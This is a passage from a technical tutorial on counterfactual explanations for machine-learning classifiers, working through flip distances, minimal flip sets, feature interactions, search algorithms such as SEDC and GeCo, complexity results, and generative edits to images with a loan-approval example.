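Suppose we measure the combined change by Euclidean distance. For a change of a given length, the score gains most when each feature moves in proportion to its weight, and the gain is then the length times the square root of the summed squared weights. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) The shortest change that closes the gap therefore has length

$$d_S=\frac{g}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\in S} w_j^2}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{d_S^2}=\sum_{j\in S}\frac{w_j^2}{g^2}=\sum_{j\in S}\frac{1}{d_j^2}$$

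With city-block distance, each unit of movement gains at most the largest weight in the set. The best plan is to spend the whole move on that feature:

$$d_S=\frac{g}{\max_{j\in S}|w_j|}=\min_{j\in S} d_j$$

In the loan example, income and savings have flip distances of 1.5 and 2.4 standard deviations if we ignore the limit on savings. Their joint Euclidean distance is 1.27, with income changing by 1.08 and savings by 0.67. Their joint city-block distance is 1.5, with only income changing.

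Both formulas need only the single-feature distances, so anyone who has those can compute the distances for pairs and triples without calling the classifier again. Every feature with a nonzero weight can flip the label on its own if it moves far enough, so no minimal flip set has more than one member.

The Euclidean formula can make a large set of features look more important than it is. If 100 features must each change by 10 deviations to flip the label alone, they need a joint change of only 1.0 to flip it together, because 100 × 1/10² = 1. The distance is short only because of the Euclidean measure, not because the classifier combines the features in any special way.

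### Limits create combinations

Once each feature has a permitted range, it can add only so much to the score. If feature *j* can move by at most *u_j* in the helpful direction, a set flips the label when

$$\sum_{j\in S}|w_j|\,u_j\;\ge\; g$$

In the loan example, the gap is 1.2. Income can add 1.6, savings 0.7, debt repaid 0.6, and years in job and time since the last late payment 0.4 each. Income alone and savings with debt repaid are the minimal flip sets already found. No other pair without income adds more than 1.1, so the two remaining minimal flip sets must be triples.

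| Minimal flip set | Most it can add | Shortest change by city-block distance | City-block distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 | Income 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Savings, debt | 1.3 | Savings 1.4, debt 1.67 | 3.07 | 2.18 |
| Savings, years, late payment | 1.5 | Savings 1.4, years 1.0, late payment 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.79 |
| Years, debt, late payment | 1.4 | Years 1.0, debt 2.0, late payment 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.43 |

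The shortest city-block change moves the feature with the largest weight until it closes the gap or reaches its limit, then the one with the next largest weight, and so on. Savings goes to its limit of 1.4 and adds 0.7, which leaves 0.5 of the gap. Debt repaid adds 0.3 per deviation, so it has to move by 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67 deviations.

The first triple needs a shorter total move than the pair, 2.9 deviations against 3.07. Both start by moving savings to its limit, which leaves 0.5 still to gain. The pair gains this by moving debt 1.67 deviations. The triple instead moves years in job, which gains more per deviation than debt but reaches its limit after 1.0, with 0.1 still to gain. Late payment gains 0.2 per deviation, but it only has to supply that last 0.1, so the two features together move 1.5. An analyst who stopped at pairs would miss this shorter route. Changing more features can mean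 a shorter total move, so a report should give both the number of features and the total distance.

Which combinations are minimal flip sets depends on the features' ranges as well as their weights. If savings could rise by 2.4 deviations, savings alone could flip the label, so savings and debt would no longer be a minimal flip set. If savings could rise by only 1.1, the pair would add 1.15 and just miss the threshold.

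An analyst can also limit the length of the whole change instead of each feature's range, as *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) does. The paper's example classifier has three numerical features and returns label 1 when the first feature is between 0 and 2 and four times the first feature is at least the sum of the other two. The instance has the value 1 for all three features, so its label is 1. With a city-block limit of 1, only a change to the first feature can flip the label.

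A Euclidean limit of 1.5 gives a different list for the same instance. The second feature would have to rise by slightly more than 2 on its own, and so would the third, so neither can flip the label alone within this limit. But if both rise by slightly more than 1, the combined change has a length of about 1.42, which is within the limit, so the two features together form a minimal flip set. With city-block distance, two rises of 1 have the same total length as one rise of 2, so any limit that allows this pair also allows each feature alone.

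### Why minimal flip sets are enough

Five loan features form 31 non-empty sets. Of these, 22 are flip sets, made up of all 16 that contain income and six that don't. Only four need listing, because any larger set that contains a flip set can also flip the label if the extra features stay where they are. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) uses this fact to rule out many sets at a time. Bassan and Katz likewise count a pair only if neither member flips the label alone.

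We can work out from the four minimal sets which of the 31 sets can flip the label, but not every distance. Savings, years and debt form a flip set that is not minimal, because savings and debt can flip the label without years. But its city-block distance is 1.4 + 1.0 + 0.33 = 2.73, shorter than that of any minimal set without income. To find the nearest flip that leaves income unchanged, an analyst therefore has to let all the other features move.

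"Minimal" can also mean "fewest features", a stricter condition. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) defines both versions and works mostly with the stricter one. For the loan, the stricter version would leave only {income} and drop the other four features from the report. That may suit an applicant who wants one thing to change, but it is a poor choice for anyone studying what the decision depends on.

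If changing a set of features can flip the label, so can any larger set that contains it, provided the extra features are allowed to keep their values. Bertossi gives a classifier with three yes-or-no features and an instance with the values 0, 1, 1. Changing the second feature flips the label, and so does changing it together with either of the others, but changing all three restores the original label. The three features still form a flip set if the first and third are allowed to keep their values. A program that changes every feature in a set would wrongly record that these three are not a flip set.

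This matters for images, where programs often blank out whole regions. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) checked 100 sets of regions that flipped a classifier's label for pictures of cats. For 96 sets, no smaller subset also flipped the label. Two could be reduced, and the check ran out of time on the other two.

Counterfactual programs for tabular data often change features unnecessarily. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, once with ensembles of decision trees and once with small neural networks. Their program returned one minimal flip set per prediction. On the tree ensembles, these sets averaged 1.97 features, with a median of one. The optimisation method of Wachter and colleagues changed 20.6 features on average, and Growing Spheres changed 3.5. Some of that difference comes from what each method minimises. *Calculating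 and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) presents a chart that marks which parts of a proposed change already flip the label. In its example, the change of occupation is unnecessary.

A median of one means that the program found a set with just one feature for at least half of the predictions. The median was also one on the neural networks, but the largest set had 25 features. The networks' features could take any value in their domains, and narrower ranges would tend to produce larger sets.

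Ignatiev and colleagues also record which unchanged features a flip relies on. In their small example, the label is 1 if the first two features are both 1 or if the third is 1. The instance has the values 1, 0, 0 and the label 0. Changing the second feature to 1 flips the label only if the first stays at 1, whereas changing the third to 1 flips it whatever the other two values are, so changing the third is more dependable. If the instance is instead 0, 0, 0, changing the third feature alone still flips the label, but the first two must change together to flip it.

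### Mapping a pair on a grid

A flip distance gives only the nearest point where a pair flips the label. To see the whole region, choose several values for each feature across its permitted range, including both ends, and classify the instance at every combination with the other features fixed. For savings and debt in the loan example, three values each give nine scores:

| Rise in savings | Debt repaid +0 | Debt repaid +1.0 | Debt repaid +2.0 |
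|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 0.7 | −0.85 | −0.55 | −0.25 |
| 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | **0.1** |

The top row is the one-feature search for debt, and the left-hand column is the one for savings. Neither contains an approval, so neither feature can flip the label alone. The only approval is in the corner where both features reach their limits, so the pair is a minimal flip set.

The region is a small triangle covering about 1.2 percent of the rectangle, and a grid that stopped short of the ends of the ranges could miss it. The nearest approval on this grid is at a city-block distance of 3.4, compared with the true minimum of 3.07. A grid distance is always an upper limit on the true minimum, and bisection between neighbouring cells can tighten it.

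A grid with more cells shows the shape of the boundary and how the two features work together at each point. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise points inside a right-angled triangle. Along the two edges parallel to the axes, the classification depends almost entirely on one feature, while both contribute along the slanted edge and at the corners. The same pair can therefore act jointly for one instance and separately for another. With two yes-or-no features, such as the two faults, the grid has four cells, which form the table of rules given earlier.

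*Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) draws such a map, with contours for the probability of the target label, and adds the path of a counterfactual search. In its first example, the path crosses the boundary and the label flips, but the path ends away from the real cases with the target label. Plotting the training records on the grid makes this gap easy to see.

A grid for two features is valid only while the other features keep their fixed values. If years in job rises by its permitted 1.0, every score in the table goes up by 0.4, and the approval region grows from 1.2 percent of the rectangle to about 30 percent. A practical way to examine three features is to make a grid for two of them at each of several values of the third.

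### Testing for interaction

Savings and debt flip the label only when they move together, but they don't interact in the loan score. Two features *interact* if the effect of moving one depends on the value of the other. The loan score is a weighted sum, so raising savings by one deviation adds 0.5 whatever the debt.

A first test is to compare a pair's measured Euclidean distance with the linear formula. If the two disagree, and no range limit has got in the way, the score is not linear. That is still not proof of interaction, because a score can curve in each feature separately. The test that isolates interaction uses four values of the score *f*:

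$$I=f(\text{both})-f(\text{first})-f(\text{second})+f(\text{neither})$$

The words in brackets name the features that have moved. The difference *f*(both) − *f*(second) is the effect of moving the first feature after the second has moved, and *f*(first) − *f*(neither) is the effect of moving it when the second hasn't. The contrast *I* is the difference between these two effects, so it is zero if they are equal.

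Three invented scores show why both tests are useful. In each, *a* and *b* are the changes in two features, which can only increase, and the label flips when the score reaches 0. Each feature alone has a flip distance of 1, so the formula predicts a joint Euclidean distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

| Score | Predicted distance | Actual distance | Contrast for *a* = *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 + *a* + *b* | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 |
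| −1 + *a*² + *b*² | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 |
| −1 + *a* + *b* + 2*ab* | 0.71 | 0.52 | 3 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 2 |

The second score departs from the formula only because it is curved. The third departs because each feature makes the other more effective.

The contrast has to use the score, not the label. In the loan example, the score is 0.1 if income and savings each rise by one deviation, −0.4 if only income does, −0.7 if only savings do, and −1.2 if neither does. The contrast is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7 − 1.2 = 0. With labels of 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the same four cases give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which looks like a strong interaction but comes entirely from the threshold.

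The contrast also depends on which score the analyst uses. Many classifiers turn a weighted sum into a probability with an S-shaped function, usually the logistic function. Applying it to the four loan scores gives probabilities of 0.525, 0.401, 0.332 and 0.231, and the contrast becomes 0.023. The S-shape adds a small interaction that is absent from the weighted sum. A reported contrast should therefore specify whether it refers to the probability or the weighted sum.

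One contrast tests for an interaction at only one pair of moves. If years in a job affect the score only at low salaries, a small rise in salary may leave the contrast at zero, while a larger rise makes it nonzero. The grid for a pair of features already contains the scores needed to compute the contrast for many pairs of moves.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the general formula, which adds and subtracts the results for all subsets in turn. For three features it is

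$$I_{123}=f_{123}-f_{12}-f_{13}-f_{23}+f_1+f_2+f_3-f_0$$

where the subscripts name the features that have moved. This measures what the triple adds beyond its single features and pairs. They apply the formula to averaged predictions, with unknown values filled in at random, rather than to chosen moves. For "1 OR 1" they get an interaction of −1/4.

That result comes from using the label as the prediction, so it does not show that two redundant reasons always interact. The lender with the "either" rule could start this applicant at −2, add 1 for each fault she removes, and approve at 0. The four scores are then 0, −1, −1 and −2, and the contrast is zero. If the lender approved at −1 instead, the same scores would give the "both" rule. The same additive score can therefore produce redundant or joint reasons, depending on the threshold.

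The contrast cannot be computed when a classifier returns only labels. Labels can still prove an interaction if each of two changes flips the label on its own but making both leaves it unchanged. If the effects simply added, two changes that each move the score past the threshold would together move it even further past.

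## Searching combinations without trying them all

Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If an analyst tries ten new values for each feature, the single features take 200 classifier calls, the pairs 190 × 10² = 19,000 and the triples 1,140 × 10³ = 1,140,000. Covering every set of *k* out of *p* features with *m* new values each takes

$$\binom{p}{k}\,m^k$$

calls. At a thousandth of a second per call, the twenty-feature analysis takes about 19 minutes. With 100 features, the triples alone take 45 hours.

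Searching larger sets soon becomes impractical, even if each feature has only one new value. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) explained why a classifier had labelled a user male from the 34 films the user had watched. The only change allowed was deleting films from the list. The smallest set of deletions that flipped the label had six films, and a search through all the combinations took 117 minutes to find it. There are about 1.7 million ways to choose up to six films from 34. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after checking the sets of four, of which there are more than 20 million.

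### Skipping sets that contain a known flip set

A level-by-level search skips any set that contains a known flip set, because such a set can also flip the label:

1. Search each feature alone and list the ones that flip the label.
2. Search every pair that contains no listed feature, and add the pairs that flip the label to the list.
3. Search every triple that contains no listed feature or pair, and add the triples that flip the label.
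4. Continue up to the largest size of interest, or until every remaining set contains something on the list.

Testing every single, pair and triple of the five loan features would take 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 searches. Income flips the label alone, so the search skips the four pairs and six triples that contain it. Of the six remaining pairs, only savings with debt flips the label, so the search also skips two of the four remaining triples. That leaves 5 + 6 + 2 = 13 searches. The last two triples both flip the label. Every set of four or five features contains a smaller set that flips the label, so the list of minimal flip sets is complete.

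The search saves work only if it finds flips early. If no single feature or pair flips the label, it has to try all the triples. Missing a flip also causes errors. If the steps are too coarse to detect that changing income alone flips the label, the search will wrongly list pairs that contain income as minimal flip sets.

An analyst who needs only one minimal flip set can find it faster by working down from the full set. The loan score only rises as features rise, so the analyst starts with all five at their upper limits, where the score is 2.5, then returns them to their present values one at a time, undoing any return that brings back the refusal. Returning income lowers the score to 0.9, and returning savings as well lowers it to 0.2. Returning years in job would lower it to −0.2, so that feature stays at its limit, and so do debt and late payment, for the same reason. After six calls,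 this leaves the triple of years in job, debt and late payment. Going through the features in the opposite order leaves income alone. Both are minimal flip sets, but the triple needs a total move of 4.0 deviations, compared with 1.5 for income.

### SEDC: extending the best set so far

SEDC, Martens and Provost's program for explaining web-page labels, only deletes features that are present, such as words or films. It first deletes each feature alone. If no single deletion flips the label, SEDC takes the feature whose deletion moved the score furthest towards the other label and deletes it together with each remaining feature in turn. It then keeps extending the set that has moved the score furthest among those not yet extended, until the label flips.

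If the score is a weighted sum, each deletion changes it by a fixed amount. The best set of *k* features is therefore the *k* with the largest changes, and SEDC finds it by adding one feature at a time. The classifier for the user with 34 films used a weighted sum, so SEDC would need 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 189 calls to find six films, instead of up to 1.7 million.

This guarantee holds only for linear models. Suppose a spam filter gives a message 3 points if it contains "winner" or "prize" or both, and 1 point if it contains "hurry". It labels any message with 2 or more points as spam. One message contains all three words.

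| Words deleted | Score | Label | Does SEDC try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Spam | Yes |
| hurry | 3 | Spam | Yes |
| winner | 4 | Spam | Yes |
| prize | 4 | Spam | Yes |
| hurry, winner | 3 | Spam | Yes |
| hurry, prize | 3 | Spam | Yes |
| winner, prize | 1 | Not spam | No |
| hurry, winner, prize | 0 | Not spam | Yes |

Deleting "hurry" is the only single deletion that lowers the score, so SEDC extends that set and ends up deleting all three words. It never tries deleting only "winner" and "prize", the only minimal flip set. Here the mistake is easy to repair, because putting each deleted word back in turn shows that "hurry" can return without making the message spam again.

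Ramon and colleagues tested SEDC on ten datasets of behaviour, such as Facebook likes and films watched, and three datasets of text. They trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier on each, and explained up to 300 predictions per classifier. SEDC could extend at most 50 sets, and they counted a flip only if it took at most 30 deletions. They compared SEDC with their own method, LIME-C. It uses the feature attribution method LIME to rank features by their estimated contribution to the score, then deletes them in that order until the label flips.

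| | SEDC, linear | SEDC, nonlinear | LIME-C, linear | LIME-C, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions with a flip found (average) | 99.0% | 88.5% | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| Median features deleted, by dataset | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–3 | 1–4.2 |
| Median seconds, by dataset | 0.01–0.37 | 0.01–0.39 | 0.34–3.12 | 0.39–2.16 |

The deleted-feature counts and running times cover only predictions for which every method found a flip, so they leave out the hardest cases. SEDC's median times also don't reflect its slowest searches. The longest took 212 seconds, whereas LIME-C never took more than 9 seconds.

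A dataset of activity on the photo site Flickr accounts for much of the drop from 99.0 to 88.5 percent. Each method found flips for fewer than 29 percent of the nonlinear classifier's predictions there. The instances averaged about three features, and three features allow only seven deletions, so SEDC had probably tried every deletion and none could flip the label. Without Flickr, SEDC averages 93.5 percent and LIME-C averages 97.1.

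Most of the other failures come from the search itself. Ramon and colleagues found that for some nonlinear models, no single deletion changed the score. SEDC then picked a feature at random, and a few bad picks used up its 50 extensions. On the Facebook data, it explained 70 percent of the nonlinear classifier's predictions, while LIME-C explained 93 percent. Although Martens and Provost co-wrote this comparison, the group recommends LIME-C as the best general choice and SEDC for instances with few features.

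### GeCo: a genetic search that starts with few changes

SEDC works by deletion, which doesn't apply to values such as income or age. For tabular data, *GeCo* (Schleich, Geng and colleagues, 2021) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes variations of them and retains the best.

GeCo's first population contains only cases that differ from the instance in one feature, or in one group of features that the analyst has tied together, such as education and income. It draws 20 new values for each from a file of real records. In every later round, it changes one more feature in each surviving case and also combines the best cases that changed different features. It keeps the 100 cases with the lowest value of

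$$\text{rank}(x')=\begin{cases}D & \text{if } x' \text{ has the wanted label}\\ D+1+(1-M) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *D* is the distance from the instance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *M* is the predicted probability of the wanted label. The added 1 puts every case that flips ahead of every case that doesn't. GeCo stops when the five best cases all have the wanted label and stay the same from one round to the next.

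Because GeCo keeps 100 cases, it would avoid SEDC's mistake with the spam message. It would keep all three single deletions and extend each of them, so it would reach the combined deletion of "winner" and "prize" in the next round.

Schleich and colleagues compared GeCo with four other programs on 5,000 unfavourable predictions by single decision trees, using US census records and records of credit-card customers in Taiwan. GeCo always found a flip, in under 0.3 seconds on average. On the credit-card records it changed an average of 1.27 features, while the other four changed between 2.98 and 3.97. On a small neural network trained on the census data, a program called DiCE was 15.5 times faster than GeCo, but it changed 5.3 features on average and its flips were 4.4 times as far from the instance.

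Three of the four competitors in the decision-tree test were Schleich and colleagues' own versions of other people's methods, so the comparison may make GeCo look somewhat better than it is. They tested its accuracy better with artificial classifiers for which they knew the nearest flip. Flipping the label required changing between one and twelve features. GeCo found a flip every time, at a distance close to the true minimum but not always equal to it, because it samples values at random and can miss the best one.

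### Fewer calls for monotone classifiers

A classifier is *monotone* if raising a feature can never switch the label back, for example from approved to refused. (A feature that counts against the applicant can be reversed first, as the loan table does with debt repaid.) For these classifiers, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, proved that a search can find all the smallest flip sets, with high probability, in

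$$S^{O(k)}\log d \quad\text{calls, compared with}\quad d^{\,O(k)}$$

for a level-by-level search. The symbols mean the following:

- *d* is the number of features.
- *k* is the number of features in the instance's smallest flip set.
- *S* is the classifier's *sensitivity*. For any one input, count the features that could each flip the label alone. *S* is the largest such count over all possible inputs.

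*O*(*k*) means at most a constant times *k*.

If a decision tree checks at most six features for any case, its sensitivity is at most 6, however many features the records contain, because changing a feature that the tree doesn't check for that case cannot affect the label. With *d* = 1,000, *k* = 3 and the hidden constants set to 1, the new bound is 6³ × log₂ 1,000, or about 2,150 calls, compared with a billion. The real constants are in the exponent and may be much larger than 1, so these figures show only how differently the two bounds grow.

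The theorem doesn't help with the loan classifier. For this applicant, only income can flip the label on its own, but for someone with a score of −0.1 and the same allowed changes, any one of the five features could. *S* is therefore 5, the same as *d*. Sensitivity is generally high when many features each contribute a little to the score.

Blanc and colleagues' algorithm uses a decision tree that gives exactly the same labels as the classifier, but never builds the whole tree. The instance follows one path through the tree, and any feature that can flip the label alone must appear on that path. To find pairs, the algorithm changes one feature on the path, follows the new path, and looks for a second feature there. If no path has more than *h* questions, the number of paths to explore depends on *h* and *k*, not *d*. Blanc and colleagues prove that, for monotone classifiers, a suitable tree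 exists whose depth is at most a fixed power of *S*, and that the algorithm can work out the next question with few calls.

Monotonicity lets one call to the classifier rule out many combinations. If moving every feature in a group to its most favourable value doesn't flip the label, no smaller change to those features will either. Without monotonicity, a smaller change could still flip it, as happened with the odd band of approvals for income.

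Suppose a monotone label depends on only one of 1,024 yes-or-no features. A search that changes one feature at a time may need 1,024 calls to the classifier to find it. Changing half the features together shows which half contains it, and repeated halving finds it in ten calls. Blanc and colleagues prove that searches that change only one feature at each step cannot avoid the larger number of calls. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs on every monotone classifier.

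Like Bertossi's stricter definition, the algorithm keeps only the flip sets with the fewest features. The work is theoretical, and an analyst with a few dozen features would probably do just as well with a level-by-level search that makes one call per set.

### Proving that nothing nearer exists

When SEDC or GeCo finds a flip, its distance is only an upper limit on the true minimum. To show that no nearer flip exists, a method must rule out every input within that distance, and numeric features allow infinitely many. Exact methods do this by analyzing the classifier's formula instead of running the classifier on one input after another.

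- *Integer programming* describes the classifier with linear equations and inequalities, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. A unit in a common type of neural network, the ReLU network, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. One yes-or-no variable per unit records which case applies, and everything else is linear. The solver splits the problem on these variables and discards branches that it can prove contain no better answer.
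- *Satisfiability solvers* work on logical statements. They suit decision trees, whose paths are already chains of conditions.
- *Network verification* programs check whether any input within a given distance of an instance gets a different label. They return either such an input or a proof that there is none.

Artelt and colleagues frame the search as a yes-or-no question of this kind: does any change within a given distance flip the label? Repeating the question with different distances narrows down the minimum. For the loan with all five features free and Euclidean distance, the answer is yes at 2.0, no at 1.0, yes at 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and no at 1.0625. The nearest flip is therefore between 1.0625 and 1.125 deviations away, which is consistent with the 1.10 found earlier. A heuristic can establish only the yes answers, because failing to find a flip doesn't prove that none exists.

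A heuristic can miss a flip that exists. Ignatiev and colleagues used exact solvers on the 3,755 predictions described earlier and found a flip for every one, on both tree ensembles and neural networks. The optimisation method of Wachter and colleagues failed on 294 of the tree predictions and 398 of the network predictions.

Ignatiev and colleagues' program works downwards, like the six-call search for the loan, but uses a solver to check at each step whether any flip remains. It took an average of 0.78 seconds to find a minimal flip set for the tree ensembles and 0.06 seconds for the networks. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and at most 1,121 learned numbers.

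A minimal flip set need not be the smallest. DiCE, which sampled changes at random in this comparison, found a smaller one for about 13 percent of the tree predictions and 20 percent of the network predictions. Ignatiev and colleagues ran a separate search on the tree ensembles to list every flip that provably changes the fewest features. Half of these searches finished within about two seconds, but 428 of the 3,755 reached the five-minute limit. The completed searches found a median of 19 such flips and a maximum of 17,697.

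Another exact program, MACE, translates both the classifier and any limits on the changes into a logical formula. Schleich and colleagues found that MACE took an average of 30 minutes to explain one prediction of a random forest, so they used single trees in their comparison. On those trees, GeCo's flips were nearer on average than MACE's, which would be impossible if MACE always found the nearest flip. This is probably because MACE accepts answers within a small tolerance of the minimum. In one example, it raised a person's capital gains to 4,826 dollars and added a capital loss of 20, although raising the gains to 4,787 would have been enough.

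### What a flip guarantees

A stronger guarantee is that a change flips the label whatever values the other features take. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, set out nine properties one might want from a program that produces counterfactuals and prove which are compatible. The compatible sets lead to five types of explanation. *Necessary reasons* are current values whose loss would change the label, and *sufficient reasons* are values whose presence would change it. Each kind has one version for a whole class and another for one instance, and sufficient reasons for one instance come in a strict and a lenient form.

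In their example, a classifier chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it chooses the cinema. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would choose the mountain. The preference for skiing is a lenient sufficient reason, because on a mild day the classifier chooses the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing. A hot day is a strict sufficient reason, because the classifier then chooses the beach whatever the friend likes.

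According to Amgoud and Cooper, flip sets with their new values are lenient sufficient reasons, as is the output of nearly every existing program. One call to the classifier is enough to check a lenient reason. A strict reason must guarantee the flip whatever values the other features take, so checking it requires trying every combination of those values or using a solver. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no program can always return an answer, include only changed values in it, and guarantee the flip regardless of the other features. A search for a strict reason may therefore find nothing because none exists.

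Ignatiev and colleagues avoid this by recording which unchanged features each flip relies on. These averaged 8.2 for the tree ensembles and 20.6 for the networks. The datasets averaged 27 features, so a typical flip on a network held only while most features kept their original values.

### Which classifiers are hard to search

Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no such method exists. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on finding the nearest counterfactual:

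| Classifier | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Fast |
| Single decision tree | Fast |
| Monotone classifier | Fast, but listing all counterfactuals is hard |
| Nearest neighbours, numeric features | Fast with Euclidean distance, hard with city-block distance |
| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | Hard |
| ReLU network | Hard |
| Ensemble of decision trees | Hard |

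A single tree is easy to search because each leaf covers a box of inputs. The search finds the nearest point in every box with a different label and takes the closest. In an ensemble, the boxes of different trees overlap, and the number of combinations of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

Even approximate answers can be hard to find. Artelt and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest neighbours, all with yes-or-no features, no fast method can guarantee an answer within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. Their proof uses Wachter and colleagues' objective, which combines distance with a penalty for missing the target, rather than distance alone. It turns a logic puzzle into a classifier so that reaching the target amounts to solving the puzzle, which means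 that even a method with a very loose guarantee would solve it.

These results are about the worst case, so they don't conflict with Ignatiev and colleagues' short running times on small networks. They also leave most questions about numeric features open, as Artelt and colleagues point out, and they apply when a flip may change any number of features. If the analyst stops at triples and tries a fixed list of values, the number of calls to the classifier grows only with the cube of the number of features. The twenty-feature analysis at the start of this section takes 19 minutes with any classifier that takes a millisecond per call.

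### Choosing a search

| Situation | Search | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Add features in order of the most each can contribute | Smallest flip set |
| Single decision tree | Check every leaf with another label | Nearest flip |
| Monotone classifier, a few dozen features | Level by level, with one call per set at the limits | All minimal flip sets up to the size searched |
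| Any classifier, up to about 20 features | Level by level, up to triples | All minimal flip sets up to triples, for the values tried |
| Text or behaviour, thousands of possible features | SEDC, then LIME-C if it fails | A valid flip |
| Table with many features | GeCo | A valid flip, usually a near one |
| Small network or tree ensemble, proof needed | Exact solver | No nearer flip, if the solver finishes |

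Exact solvers need the classifier's internals, so an outside auditor who can only submit cases must use one of the other searches. To prove that no pair of features can flip the label, the auditor must either try every combination of values for every pair, which is possible only with categories and counts, or know that the classifier is monotone.

If a proof is needed and the internals are available, running a heuristic first saves time. If GeCo finds a flip at a distance of 0.8, the solver only has to check for a nearer one. If the solver runs out of time, the analyst should report 0.8 as an upper limit, together with the largest distance within which the solver has ruled out a flip. For a network with millions of parameters, that second distance may be too small to be useful, leaving only the upper limit to report.

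## Changing attributes of images and text with a generative model

The searches described so far need features that are meaningful on their own, such as income and savings. A photograph's raw features are the brightness values of its pixels, and a single pixel means almost nothing by itself.

### Why pixels and words make poor features

A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values, three per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size, and that changing one value alone would flip the label only if it moved by 196,608 levels. No value can move by more than 255, so a search that changes one value at a time finds no flip, and neither does a search over pairs or triples. But if every value moves by one level in the direction that pushes the score toward the other label, the label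 flips, and nobody could see the difference between the two pictures.

Tiny changes spread over a whole picture can also flip a neural network's label, even though the network is not a weighted sum. Researchers call the changed picture an *adversarial example*. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* that an adversarial example correctly shows what would change the label, but a person who can't see the change learns nothing from it about the classifier's biases. Limiting the number of changed pixels does not solve this problem. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that such a limit would exclude a simple change in lighting, which alters every pixel.

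A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, but there are too many possible replacements to try them all. A sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 600,000 replacements of one word and 171 billion replacements of two, most of which produce nonsense. A word's effect also depends on its neighbours. Deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning, while deleting it from "not a film for children" may hardly affect the classifier's output.

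A more useful feature is an *attribute*, such as a smile, a pair of glasses or an angry tone. Changing one attribute means changing many pixels or words together, which a generative model can do.

### Moving along a direction

An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a *code*, into a picture. In one common type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a second network that classifies pictures as real or generated. The code is much shorter than the list of pixel values, often a few hundred numbers or fewer. Similar codes usually give similar pictures, and moving the code in certain directions changes a recognisable attribute.

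The search for a flip then takes four steps:

1. Encode the photograph. A second network, the encoder, estimates the code that would produce it.
2. Decode that code without changing it, and classify the resulting picture. If its label differs from the photograph's label, discard the case, because the reconstruction is already on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Run the one-feature search both ways along the direction for one attribute, decoding and classifying a new picture at each step.
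4. Save the size of the move and the pictures on both sides of the flip.

If *E* is the encoder, *G* the generator, *c* the label and **d** the direction, the flip distance is

$$d(x)=\min\{\,|\lambda| \;:\; c(G(z+\lambda\,\mathbf d))\neq c(G(z))\,\},\qquad z=E(x)$$

The number λ plays the same role as the rise in income in the loan example. To test two attributes together, the analyst moves the code along both directions and checks a grid of combinations to see where the label flips, as with savings and debt in that example.

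### Glasses and smiles

Liu and colleagues let all the attributes change at once. With *I* for the original picture, *A′* for the new attributes and *I*(*A′*) for the edited picture, they looked for

$$\min_{A'}\;\lVert I-I(A')\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad C(I(A'))=c'$$

where *C* is the classifier and *c′* the label they wanted. The distance is the sum of the changes in pixel values, but only pictures that the generator can produce are allowed, which is meant to keep adversarial patterns out. On handwritten digits, some searches that started from a 9 and aimed for a 2 or a 6 turned the picture into a 0 on the way.

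They also studied a classifier that labels celebrities' faces young or old. Their generator took named attributes, including age, as inputs. They held age fixed because otherwise the search could have just made each person look older. For three women labelled young, the search changed the other attributes until the label became "old", and all three edited pictures had glasses. In the classifier's training photographs, people labelled old wore glasses much more often than people labelled young.

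This is a plausible bias, but the evidence comes from only three faces, and hair and other attributes changed along with the glasses. The result doesn't establish that glasses alone would flip the label. Adding only glasses to the three faces would have tested that.

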